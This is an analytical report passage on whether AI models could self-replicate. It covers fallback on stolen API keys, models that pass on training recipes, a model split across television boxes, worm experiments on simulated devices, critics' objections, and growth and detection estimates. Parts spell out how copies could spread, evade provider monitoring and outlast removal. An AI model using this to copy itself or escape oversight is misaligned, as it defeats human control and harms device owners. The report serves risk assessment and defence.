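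A program might keep running after it loses its key. When calls to Grok fail, x47.c falls back on built-in actions and becomes a more ordinary botnet. A program with keys to four providers could continue until all four had revoked its keys.

Stolen accounts make the provider's job harder, because closing one also cuts off a paying customer. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) warns of an underground market in access to other companies' AI accounts. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that the fraudulent charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. That would pay for more than 600,000 tasks at the 15 cents a task that GPT-6 Luna cost in Artificial Analysis' tests. But a bill of that size attracts attention, so a large population of copies would probably lose its access quickly.

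The provider also receives every question and can refuse to answer it, so it could disable every copy that relied entirely on its model. Guan and colleagues kept their worm off commercial models to show that it could spread without anything a provider could shut off. They add that a future worm might use stolen keys as well as captured GPUs.

### Sending a recipe for a new model

A model can also pass on instructions for training its successor. In November 2026, Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this with a recipe, a short program that the model had learned by heart. One cycle has four steps:

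- Software around the model gives it a fixed phrase, and the model writes out the recipe.
- The software runs the recipe, which builds a new model with random weights.
- The recipe trains the new model on the recipe's own text until the model can reproduce it.
- The software gives the new model the same phrase, and the cycle starts again.

The simplest recipe is 1,791 bytes long and trains a model with 1,185,409 parameters. At 32 bits each, those weights would take up 4.7 MB, about 2,600 times the size of the recipe. Hintze followed this model for three generations and had each one write the recipe 20 times. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 were exact copies, and every error in the others broke the program.

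Errors are not always fatal, and they allow such models to evolve. Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier and gave each model a fixed amount of computation. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. But these models, with 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, encoded little apart from their own recipes, and none could have worked as an agent.

A recipe is too small to hold what a useful model knows, so Hintze tried a different method with Qwen3-0.6B, a pre-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters. The new model trained on the recipe and learned by distillation from its parent's text and next-token probabilities. After 2 billion tokens, most of the recipes it wrote worked, but on standard benchmarks it had recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing. Training took two days on an H200, a data-centre GPU, or three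 on an RTX 5090 gaming card.

More training might not bring the new model up to its parent's level. The curve that best fits Hintze's results levels off when the new model has made up 41% of the parent's lead, though a straight line fits about as well. Hintze also estimates that 10 billion tokens, or 10 to 16 days of work, would give the new model about two thirds of what its parent knows. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they are based on different measures.

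Copying the weights would have been much quicker, and the copy would have been exact. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights are 1.2 GB, which a 20-megabit line can send in eight minutes. Three days of training would be faster than the transfer only on a line slower than 37 kilobits a second.

Even the saving in bandwidth disappears if the parent is on another machine, because it is needed throughout the training. Two billion tokens of its text would come to about 9 GB, nearly eight times the size of its weights. Sending its full set of probabilities for each token as well would add 600 terabytes, at 2 bytes for each of Qwen3's roughly 150,000 possible tokens. In practice the parent's weights have to be on the receiving machine already, and then there is no need to train a copy.

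The new model could instead learn from public text, as the original did. A standard estimate of the work is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 36 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.3 × 10²³ operations. A graphics card running nonstop at 100 trillion operations a second would need 41 years to do that many.

Writing a recipe also takes a much larger model than the one in the distillation test. Hintze asked 34 models to write one. Five of the nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of the seven open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters he reached online. None of the 18 models he ran himself at 4 bits succeeded, although he tested most of the larger ones in only one conversation. The smallest model to succeed was Qwen3.6-27B, which had also copied itself in Palisade's tests. It is 45 times the size of the model in the distillation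 test, and that model needed extra training just to repeat a recipe another model wrote.

Hintze is more concerned about very small models, and thinks one could feasibly be evolved to exploit a particular security flaw. Such a model would be easy to copy, but it would resemble mutating malware more than an escaped AI agent.

### Data, hardware and outside dependence

The next table compares the four methods with sending the whole model. The first and third rows use the 17.6 GB file of a 4-bit 27B model, and the figure for questions is the rough estimate of 23 MB per target.

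| Method | What the parent sends | Hardware on the new machine | What the copy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the whole model | 17.6 GB and the harness | a 32 GB graphics card or similar | nothing after the transfer |
| Send questions to a GPU host | the harness (the copy then exchanges 23 MB per target) | almost any computer | a GPU host that stays within reach |
| Download from a public site | the harness (the site sends 17.6 GB) | a 32 GB graphics card or similar | the site, until the download finishes |
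| Call a commercial model | 16.4 MB in Fetterman's example (the copy then exchanges text) | almost any computer | the provider and a working account |
| Recipe for a tiny model | 1,791 bytes | an ordinary computer | software that runs the recipe |
| Recipe for a 0.6B model | the recipe, plus 1.2 GB of weights if the parent is elsewhere | an RTX 5090 for three days | the parent model, until training ends |

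A population of copies could combine these methods, for example by downloading weights to any machine with a GPU and having the other machines send their questions there. It would still need at least one machine big enough to hold a capable model, unless it could split the model across several small devices, an approach Anthropic tried with television boxes in October.

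## A model split across television boxes, October 2026

A model too big for one machine can still run if several machines each hold part of it. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study by Zhou and Freeman on whether AI models could spread among household devices without a data centre. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes and ran a 26B model across them. In separate experiments, they had AI agents install models on different kinds of computers and spread across a simulated network.

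No single experiment covered the whole process. The researchers, rather than an agent, set up the model on the television boxes, and the agent that spread across the simulated network used a model far too large for such boxes.

### Dividing a model by layers

Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers representing the newest token, changes those numbers, and passes the list to the next layer. The last layer's output determines the next token. A layer needs only the list from the layer before it and its own stored keys and values, so different layers can run on different machines.

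爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) explains that the Anthropic team used this kind of division, which other researchers had already tried on consumer machines. The model was Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 30 layers, so an even split would put two layers on each box. For each new token:

- The first box looks up the token's list of numbers and runs it through its own layers.
- It sends the result to the second box, which does the same with its layers, and so on down the line.
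- The last box picks the next token and sends it back to the first box.

At 4 bits, the weights take up 14.4 GB, or just under 1 GB per box. Each box also stores the key-value cache for only its own layers. A box with 4 GB of memory has room for both, along with the operating system.

Very little data passes between the boxes. If the list has 3,000 numbers (a round figure for a model of this size) at 2 bytes each, it takes up 6 KB. Fourteen transfers from box to box add up to 84 KB per token, which a network running at 100 megabits a second can carry in about 7 milliseconds.

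Data centres often divide models differently, giving every GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs work on each token together, but they must combine their results about twice per layer, or 60 times per token for this model. That works well over the very fast links inside a cluster. Between homes, where a message might take 40 milliseconds to arrive, 60 exchanges would add 2.4 seconds to every token, compared with 0.6 seconds if the model were divided by layers.

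### Why the boxes are slow

The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, as Saxton and two Chinese technology outlets report. That is one token every 2.6 seconds. 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026) compares the arrangement to an assembly line in which each box has to wait for the one before it. The boxes can't start on the next token early, because the model hasn't chosen it yet. With identical boxes,

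time per token = number of boxes × (calculation time on each box + delay in passing on the result)

The measured speed works out to 171 milliseconds per box. With a single stream of text, each box is idle 14/15 of the time. Adding boxes gives the group more memory but does not speed up text generation.

The size of the file explains little of the delay. Only 3.8 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token, so the boxes together read about 2.1 GB per token, which takes 0.21 seconds at an estimated 10 GB a second. Moving the data between boxes takes 0.007 seconds, and local network latency of 2 milliseconds per message adds another 0.03. Together these take about a quarter of a second, a tenth of the measured time.

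Slow processors could account for most of the rest. Each token requires about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or 7.6 billion in total. A chip that did 3 billion a second on this kind of work would take about 2.5 seconds. Most computers calculate fast enough that memory bandwidth limits their speed, but a $55 television box may not. Inefficient software could also contribute.

If calculation is the bottleneck, moving the boxes to separate homes would slow the model only modestly. With a delay of 40 milliseconds per message, each token would take 3.2 seconds instead of 2.6. Each box would send about 15 kilobits a second, which any home connection could handle.

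A mixture-of-experts model also suits slow processors better than a dense one when memory comes from adding more boxes. The dense Gemma 4 12B roughly matches the 26B mixture-of-experts model at using tools and would fit on half as many boxes. But it uses all 12 billion parameters for every token, so on these processors it would write about a third as fast, roughly one token every eight seconds.

Splitting by layers stops working for the largest models. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers, or about 6.2 GB per layer at 4.5 bits per parameter. A single layer would not fit on a 4 GB box, so the boxes would have to split each layer and exchange data far more often. R1 also has nearly ten times as many active parameters as Gemma, so calculation alone would take about 25 seconds per token, or a month for 100,000 tokens.

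### Three days for one task

An agent would need about three days to write 100,000 tokens on the 15 boxes. That is a realistic amount for a hard task, since Qwen3.8-27B averaged 110,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. The next table compares the boxes with two single machines running the same model.

One machine is an old storage server without a GPU. Findley (2026) measured 5.2 tokens a second on it in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*. The other is the MacBook Pro from earlier comparisons, listed in the table at its theoretical maximum of 178 tokens a second.

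| Text written | 15 television boxes | Old server | MacBook Pro, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50-token command | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 10 seconds | under a second |
| 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 43 minutes | 3 minutes 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 50,000 tokens | 36 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100,000 tokens | 71 hours | 5 hours 21 minutes | 9 minutes |

Findley's server cost under $300, while 15 boxes at $55 cost $825. The server was also 13 times faster, even though its 8-bit weights made it read more data per token than 4-bit weights would have. Television boxes are therefore a poor choice for anyone buying hardware to run this model. They matter for self-replication only because households own so many cheap devices and few people monitor them.

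At this speed, an agent would also have trouble with anything that has a time limit. If a connection closed after ten minutes without activity, the model would have written only about 230 tokens by then. An agent can plan around some of these limits, but only if it knows about them.

The agent can read faster than it writes because it already has all the text it needs to read. The first box can start on the next part while the second works on the previous one, so all 15 stay busy. If calculation is the limit, the agent could read about six tokens a second. At that rate, 16,000 tokens of log files would still take about 45 minutes.

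The group also has to stay together. If every box has the same independent chance *p* of staying online for three days, then

chance that all 15 stay online = p¹⁵

The chance that every box stays running is 86% if each has a 99% chance of doing so, and 46% if each has a 95% chance. When a box drops out, the group stops until another one takes over its layers. Sending the replacement its 0.96 GB of weights over a 20-megabit line takes about six and a half minutes. The lost part of the cache is harder to replace, because the group has to process the earlier text again to rebuild it.

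Zhou and Freeman argue that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. This argument applies to a large population of groups, but unplugging any one of the 15 boxes in a group interrupts that group.

### Trading speed for ability

A smaller model on a single box would write much faster. The mobile version of Gemma 4 E4B could write up to about 5 tokens a second if the processor were fast enough. Splitting the 26B model across 15 boxes therefore makes sense only if the task needs the larger model's ability. The 26B model scores 82% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 59% for E4B.

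Saxton gives an example of how the smallest models fail. He put a 1B model on the single-board computer that runs part of his house, gave it three rules, and listed three devices it was allowed to control. The model followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33. It then reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial of an older model, but an agent that makes this kind of error could also invent a file or falsely report that an installation succeeded.

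### Two million boxes

Two million boxes would form about 133,000 groups of 15. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the groups would write 52,000 tokens a second in total. An estimate of 80,000 tokens a second for the same fleet would be too high unless each model ran at the same speed on about ten boxes, or each group worked on more than one stream of text.

Either assumption could be reasonable. The 4-bit weights would fit on as few as five boxes if each had 3 GB free, but that would leave no room for context. A group could also run several agents at once. While the second box works on one agent's token, the first can start on another's, so 15 agents would in theory keep every box busy. The group would write 5.9 tokens a second in total, though each agent would get only 0.39. Memory would not prevent this, because 15 agents with 16,000 tokens of context apiece would need about 11 GB of cache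 in total, spread across all the boxes.

About 290 MacBooks running at their theoretical maximum could match the fleet's total of 52,000 tokens a second. The boxes would cost $110 million to buy. Each agent in the fleet would need at least three days to finish a 100,000-token task, so the fleet would be better suited to many small, separate jobs than to one difficult problem.

### Installing models on unfamiliar hardware

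The second part of the study tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could install Llama 3.1 8B and get inference running on hardware it had not seen before. 差评 reports that the test covered Nvidia and AMD hardware, as well as Windows and Mac computers. 爱范儿 says the machines ranged from a Jetson Nano, a small hobbyist board, to a computer with an RTX 4090 gaming card. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of the nine hardware types.

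爱范儿 calls setting up the software the most underestimated part of replication. An agent has to choose software that suits the processor, find versions that work together, and deal with errors specific to that machine. Palisade's tests support this view, since GPT-5.4 failed most often at starting the model server.

The Palisade agents had to install much larger models on GPU servers, and most of them had to break in first, so the two results are hard to compare directly. Still, a 9B model that can handle eight kinds of hardware is a clear improvement since March 2025, when none of the 15 models below 14 billion parameters in the second Fudan study managed to install a copy.

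The figure of eight out of nine counts types of hardware, so it does not measure how often an attempt succeeds. The success rates Nolan reports give a better idea. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

That is a large gain for a few pages of text. At 45%, an agent needs 2.2 attempts on average for each success, and at 84% it needs 1.2. Over a chain of five copies, the difference grows:

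| Success rate | Chance that five copies in a row succeed |
|---|---|
| 45% every time | 2% |
| 45% for the first copy, then 84% | 22% |
| 84% every time | 42% |

The 84% figure is the highest for any later generation, so the second and third rows are optimistic. Palisade found the opposite trend, with success rates falling from one hop to the next, though each hop also involved breaking into a different application.

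Notes work for the same reason a good harness does. The first agent wastes time on software that doesn't suit the machine, and the next one reads what went wrong and avoids it. The model needs no retraining, and the notes add almost nothing to the size of the copy. They should help most when the devices are alike. A note about one brand of television box may be useless or misleading on another, and mistaken notes would pass from copy to copy along with the good ones.

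### Eight simulated devices

The third test came closest to full replication. According to Nolan, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them, and set up a working model on each. A firewall isolated the test network.

GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. 差评 counts 39 successful installations and one failure, so the fifth trial must have missed a single machine. (Forty installations means eight per trial, so the count seems to include the machine where the worm started.)

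The two figures agree well. If each installation had an independent 97.5% chance of success, the worm would reach all eight machines 82% of the time. With only five trials, though, the true rate of reaching all eight could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test that completed every step. Zhou and Freeman report that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. This is expected in a long task, where errors compound.

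GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself, so this was not self-replication in the strict sense. Claude Opus 4.6 also copied a different model in the Palisade tests. A worm that had to rely on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, for decisions would almost certainly have stopped spreading. The later copies presumably still depended on GLM-5.2 running elsewhere, much as the copies in the Toronto experiment depended on models running on pooled GPUs.

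The simulated devices may also have had more memory than real ones. A typical 4-bit file of Llama 3.1 8B is about 4.9 GB, which would not fit on a 4 GB television box. A real worm would have to install a smaller model on each box or split a larger one across several. Splitting a model is harder than the installation GLM-5.2 performed.

### The critics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected the study the day after it came out or sooner. Nolan quotes three of his objections:

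- The researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs.
- The researchers explicitly told the programs to spread.
- The researchers deliberately left the target machines open, so the programs needed no login.

He called the experiment "engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". He also accused Anthropic of confusing speculation with demonstrated ability.

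The objection about open access is correct, so 39 out of 40 can't be used to estimate how a worm would do in the real world. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. In Toronto, the worm had to exploit a weakness that the researchers had left on each machine, and it took control of only 70% of the machines.

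The Anthropic experiment tested what happens after a model gains access to machines, so leaving them open was a reasonable choice. Many cheap household devices have poor security, and some might be almost as easy to get into, but the experiment did not measure how many there are or whether a model could find them.

The instructions matter less, because the study measured what models can do, and a person who wanted to release such a worm would give it the same instructions. The experiment could not support a claim that models are likely to start spreading on their own initiative, and Kurtzer's point would count against such a claim.

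His complaint about the testing software is more serious. A replicator has to keep spreading without outside help, so each copy must be able to start the next. If the researchers' software launched the agents, the test shows that GLM-5.2 can do the work of spreading, but not that the spread would continue on its own. In that case, and because the copy was an 8B model rather than GLM-5.2, the test demonstrated installation but not self-replication.

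Whether the study "failed to demonstrate the headline" depends on which headline he meant. His post rejected the claim that AI models can already spread without data centres. The study's title says only that they "may be capable" of it, and its opening says that small models may be months away from doing so. The title still suggests more than the evidence supports, since a reader could easily take it to mean that some existing model might already manage it on household devices, and the tests give no example of one that can.

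In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, another critic, Bonifacic (2026), called the threat "less novel than it seems". Ordinary worms have spread among household devices for years. One called Mirai infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016 with a program of well under a megabyte. But a copy of the 4-bit Gemma model is more than 14,000 times larger, and it needs far more memory and time to do anything.

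Zhou and Freeman reply that an AI worm, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices on its own. The test on nine types of hardware gives this some support. But a criminal who wants to infect many identical boxes can write one small program, and a model would add little. The worm's adaptability is an advantage only when the devices are so varied that nobody would write a program for each, or when defenders block one approach and the worm has to find another.

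Anthropic concedes much of the critics' case. Saxton reports that the researchers call their results an upper bound because access was left open. They also write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and they expect one to be slow, with a doubling time of days. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) also notes that the study did not demonstrate a fully autonomous worm in the wild.

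### From separate tests to a replicator

The next table shows who did the work in each experiment and what the result supports by itself.

| Experiment | Who did the work | Model installed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television boxes | the researchers | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | a 26B model can run without any machine of more than 4 GB |
| Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | a small model can set up inference on varied machines |
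| Notes for later copies | small models | a model on the new machine | written notes can improve setup without retraining |
| Eight simulated devices | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | a large model can complete every step when access is open |

The claim that a small model could soon spread among household devices requires all four results to hold for the same model on the same hardware. They do not yet, because, according to 爱范儿, the models that can complete the whole process are too big for the boxes. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will be able to complete it by the end of 2026.

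None of the experiments tested whether a model could copy itself onto a group of machines that have to run it together. GLM-5.2 had to set up one model on one machine at a time. A 26B model with the same skill, running on 15 boxes, would have to prepare 15 more, divide the weights among them, and get them working together before it had one replica. Generating one stream of text, the original 15 boxes would write 100,000 tokens in three days, which is fewer than 7,000 for each new box. That might be enough if the model had notes and ready-made scripts. If each new box needed 100,000 tokens, the job would take about six weeks.

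Running 15 agents at once, each preparing one box, could in theory bring this back to three days. A small model would then have to coordinate 15 slow agents that share hardware, on boxes whose owners might unplug them at any time. If one box in 20 dropped out every three days, the original group would have a less than even chance of finishing the job without interruption.

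## Forecasts of how fast copies could spread

How fast copies multiply depends mainly on how long each copying attempt takes and how often it succeeds. In 2026, Palisade's simulator produced thousands of replicas in half a day, while Anthropic projected that a population on cheap household devices would take days to double. The difference comes almost entirely from how fast the hardware generates text.

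### A simple growth model

Suppose every copy keeps trying to make another, each attempt takes time *t*, and each succeeds with probability *q*. One round of attempts turns 100 copies into 100 × (1 + *q*), so

doubling time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + q)

Palisade's three hops between continents took 54 minutes each on average. If every attempt succeeded, the number of copies would double every 54 minutes. The next table applies the formula to some of the success rates from Palisade's tests, starting from one copy.

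| Success rate | Doubling time | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54 minutes | 10,000 |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 63 minutes | 2,700 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 2 hours 11 minutes | 45 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop) | 3 hours 35 minutes | 10 |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third hop) | 10 hours 42 minutes | 2 |

Lowering the success rate from 100% to 33% makes the doubling time only 2.4 times as long, but leaves 230 times fewer copies after 12 hours. Small errors in *t* and *q* therefore produce very large errors in any forecast that runs for more than a few doublings.

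The 54-minute figure is also favourable because it comes from three successful hops by agents that already had the address of the next machine. Outside a laboratory, *t* has to include the time spent searching for a target. If the search added ten hours to each attempt, the doubling time at 33% would rise from about two hours to more than 26 hours.

The worm that Guan and colleagues tested in Toronto had to choose its own targets, so it gives some idea of the delay. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, says it found about 80% of weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those, and then installed a copy 88% of the time. Clark multiplies these rates to get a success rate of about 37% for a full attack. If each attempt took 54 minutes, a worm with that success rate would reach half of the 33 machines in about ten hours. The real one took about five days, a doubling time of roughly a day. Some of that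 delay came from the experimental set-up, because all the copies in a trial shared models that could answer only about ten queries at a time.

### Limited machines and active defenders

Copies also run out of suitable machines, and defenders remove some of them. Both effects fit into one line:

copies after a round = copies before it × (1 + q × share of suitable machines still free − m)

Here *m* is the share of copies that defenders remove in each round, which equals the attempt time divided by the average life of a copy. While nearly all the machines are still free, the reproduction number is

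R = q ÷ m

because a copy lasts 1 ÷ *m* rounds on average and produces *q* further copies in each. The next table uses 54-minute attempts that succeed 33% of the time, again starting from one copy.

| Assumptions | R | After 12 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited machines, no removal | unlimited | 45 | 2,000 | 4 million |
| 1,000 machines, no removal | unlimited | 43 | 740 | 1,000 |
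| 1,000 machines, copies last 6 hours on average | 2.2 | 9 | 73 | 520 |
| 1,000 machines, copies last 2 hours on average | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

A limited supply of machines has almost no effect on the growth in copies for the first 12 hours, then slows it to a stop. The limit affects the final number of copies much more than how long they take to spread. With 10,000 machines instead of 1,000, the copies would take only about seven hours longer to reach half their final number.

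Removal slows growth from the start. In the third row, the population levels off at about 545 copies, a fraction 1 − 1/R of the machines, because new copies then only replace the ones owners remove. This assumes that owners delete the copy but leave the weakness in place. If they also fixed the weakness, the number of vulnerable machines would shrink until the outbreak ended.

When R is below one, the population dies out, though not always immediately. In the last row, the first copy would lead to fewer than three others on average. When R is above one, an outbreak that starts from a single copy can still die out by chance, with a probability of roughly 1 ÷ R. The outbreak in the third row would therefore die out almost half the time.

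To stop this population from growing, defenders would have to remove copies within 2 hours 44 minutes on average. Most human investigations are too slow for that, though an automatic system might be fast enough. If removal took ten days, the time companies typically take to detect an intrusion, it would lengthen the population's doubling time by about a minute.

### Hours on GPU servers, days on television boxes

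Palisade built its simulator from the replication times and success rates it had measured. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 hours in this simulation. The growth model gives almost the same number, 13,270 copies, after 16 rounds of 45 minutes with an 81% success rate in each. The 45 minutes is the midpoint of the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues report for each replication. Using the 54-minute average from the intercontinental run instead would reduce the total to 2,700.

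The match suggests the simulator gives every replica Opus 4.6's success rate. In the actual tests, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded on only 19% of its own first hops. If one copy of Opus kept installing Qwen models and those spread at their own rate, there would be about 65 replicas after 12 hours, compared with about 13,000 in the simulation. Reaching 13,000 would require a model with Opus's skill that can copy its own weights to the target and run on the target's hardware.

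The assumption of unlimited targets also fails quickly. Palisade ran the Qwen model on two H100s, so 13,000 replicas would occupy 26,000 of them, worth $650 million to $780 million. Another 12 hours at the same rate would bring the total to about 170 million replicas, which would need at least 17 times as many data-centre GPUs as Guan and colleagues estimate Nvidia shipped in four years. Palisade describes the simulation as an upper limit, and it is best read as a calculation of what the measured rates would imply if nothing else limited the spread.

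Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have "a doubling time of days". The speed of their television boxes supports this. A group of 15 boxes would need 71 hours to write 100,000 tokens. If that were enough to set up another group and 45% of attempts succeeded, the number of groups would double every five and a half days. The 45% is the first-generation success rate of the small models that set up inference in Anthropic's tests. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports that later generations, which had notes from earlier ones, succeeded 61% to 84% of the time. Those rates would cut the doubling time to between 4.3 and 3.4 days.

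This calculation favors fast copying because it assumes the agent can prepare a whole group of boxes with the amount of text it might need for one hard task. If each of the 15 new boxes took 100,000 tokens and the agent prepared them one after another, doubling would take nearly three months. The experiments can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the spread across eight simulated devices was not limited by how slowly such devices generate text.

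The next table lists the estimates together. The home figure uses the earlier estimate of 2 hours 43 minutes per hop for a 4-bit 27B model on a 20-megabit upload line.

| Population | Time per attempt | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers, as in Palisade's simulator | 45 minutes | 81% | 53 minutes |
| GPU servers, Qwen3.6-27B | 54 minutes | 33% | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| Gaming computers in homes, Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits | 2 hours 43 minutes | 33% | 6 hours 36 minutes |
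| Toronto network | not comparable | about 37% | about a day, from the observed spread |
| Groups of 15 television boxes | 71 hours | 45% | 5.5 days |

Copies on television boxes take about 150 times as long to double as copies on the servers in the simulator. Longer attempts account for a factor of 95, and the lower success rate for a factor of 1.6. Slower token generation could explain nearly all of the factor of 95, since an A100 can generate up to 36 tokens a second with Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits, 92 times as many as the boxes generated together. Moving the weights adds little time because a home line could upload the 14.4 GB Gemma model in 96 minutes, about 2% of a 71-hour attempt.

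The two projections are compatible because they apply the same kind of growth to very different hardware. Neither includes a realistic search for targets.

### How many machines are available?

The supply of machines is much harder to estimate than the doubling time. Air and colleagues give no count of suitable GPU servers, but there is a precedent for software spreading across household devices. According to 华尔街见闻, the Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand Android television boxes and cheap routers.

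The next table gives rough estimates for three kinds of hardware. The data-centre row is based on Guan and colleagues' estimate of 15 to 20 million GPUs and a guess that one in 1,000 is reachable, poorly defended and idle. The gaming row is based on guesses that there are two million cards with at least 24 GB of memory and that an attacker could use one in 100 of them. The last row treats every Kimwolf device as a box with 4 GB of memory.

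| Hardware | Room for | Combined writing speed (tokens a second) | Time to fill half, with no removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs | 15,000 to 20,000 copies of a 27B model | 540,000 to 720,000 | 31 hours |
| Gaming cards | 20,000 copies of a 27B model | about 1 million | 4 days |
| Television boxes | 133,000 copies of a 26B model | 52,000 | 3 months |

The guessed shares could easily be ten times too high or too low. That would change the number of copies tenfold, but the time to reach that number by only three or four doubling times.

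The television boxes could hold the most copies but would do the least work. 华尔街见闻 estimates that together they would match about 40 H100s, based on a total of 80,000 tokens a second. At 52,000 tokens a second, they would match 26. Somebody could buy that many GPUs for less than $1.2 million, so the copies on television boxes would add very little to a well-funded attacker's computing power. They would matter mainly because they would be spread among so many owners.

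Kimwolf's two million is probably too high an estimate of the devices that could help run copies. Cheap routers seldom have enough spare memory for a 1 GB share of the model, and a group works well only if its boxes are online at the same time and can reach one another. Many of the boxes may also already be running malware, whose operators would have reason to remove a rival that used up the memory. On the other hand, Kimwolf is only one botnet, and its figure is based on machines that attackers actually took over, unlike the data-centre and gaming estimates.

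Gaming cards are idle for more of the day than expensive data-centre GPUs, but gaming computers are often switched off, and the owner would notice if a copy of the model slowed down a game.

### Would anyone notice?

A copy leaves traces because it has to move gigabytes of weights and then use a processor for hours. Air and colleagues list large transfers, unusual GPU activity, new model-server processes and network scanning among the signs a defender could look for. For several reasons, they doubt that these signs would be enough, including that such activity is routine among people who work with AI models.

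Television boxes are a different case because nobody expects them to run language models. 华尔街见闻 repeats the argument that an internet provider would easily spot a television box that suddenly started transferring several gigabytes of data.

A provider might not notice a television box downloading its 0.96 GB share of the Gemma model, because high-definition video uses about 3 GB an hour, or as much data in about 20 minutes. Uploads are a better signal, since a television box normally receives far more data than it sends. If 15 boxes each sent their share to a new group, each would upload nearly a gigabyte in one go, which a provider could notice without inspecting the contents. But the provider would miss replicas that downloaded their weights from a public site, unless it also tracked where televisions usually get their data.

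Processor load could also be a weak signal. If a group of 15 boxes ran one agent, the load on each box would average about 7%, which an owner is unlikely to notice, although the lost memory might make video stutter. Running 15 agents at once would keep every box constantly busy, making the population easier to find.

Judging by Kimwolf, owners rarely notice an infection, or at least rarely act on it. But security researchers still found Kimwolf and estimated its size. Defenders can study a few infected devices and use what they learn to find the rest, so they don't need every owner to be alert.

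Slow growth leaves more time to respond. If the number of groups doubled every five and a half days, it would take 37 days to go from 100 to 10,000. On GPU servers, copies that doubled every 2 hours 11 minutes would make the same hundredfold increase in 14 and a half hours.

The same removal rate also slows growth more in a population that spreads slowly. If groups of boxes lasted ten days on average, their reproduction number would be 1.5 and their doubling time would rise from 5.5 days to 14. Removing them within 6.6 days on average would stop the spread. Removal after ten days would make almost no difference on GPU servers, as calculated above.

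If a group can't replace a lost box, an average group life of 6.6 days corresponds to an average box life of 99 days. Owners who unplugged or reset their boxes about every three months would therefore stop the spread, even without knowing anything was wrong. To keep spreading, a replicator would have to be good at repairing its groups, an ability that none of Anthropic's experiments tested.

Shipping devices with better security would lower the success rate. 华尔街见闻 mentions a British law that bans weak default passwords on connected devices. If such rules halved the success rate, the reproduction number of 1.5 would fall to about 0.76 and the population would die out. The rules would apply only to new devices, though, so the effect would build up over years.

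### Would small models be ready by the end of 2026?

All the household estimates assume that a model small enough for the hardware can carry out the whole process. In October, GLM-5.2 could complete the process in Anthropic's simplified test, but models of up to 30 billion parameters could not. Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and small replicators might be possible soon after.

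According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model in Artificial Analysis' tests and came close to the leading commercial models on several agent benchmarks. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in *GLM 5.2 is the new best open model*, thought it was at least as good as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The forecast is plausible if small models are six months behind the frontier, but not if they are a year behind. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.8 after that. A small model could therefore have matched Opus 4.8 in August 2026 at the earliest with a six-month lag, or February 2027 with a twelve-month lag. The longer lag is the better guess for unfamiliar work, such as getting software to run on a strange television box.

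Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, makes the trend harder to interpret. *GLM 5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and common tasks, and worse on less common ones. If so, forecasts based on benchmark scores will give dates that are too early. The same post suggests that the best commercial models may no longer be available to distil from, which could slow the trend. However, GLM-5.2's weights are public, so developers of small models can still distil from the model they are trying to match.

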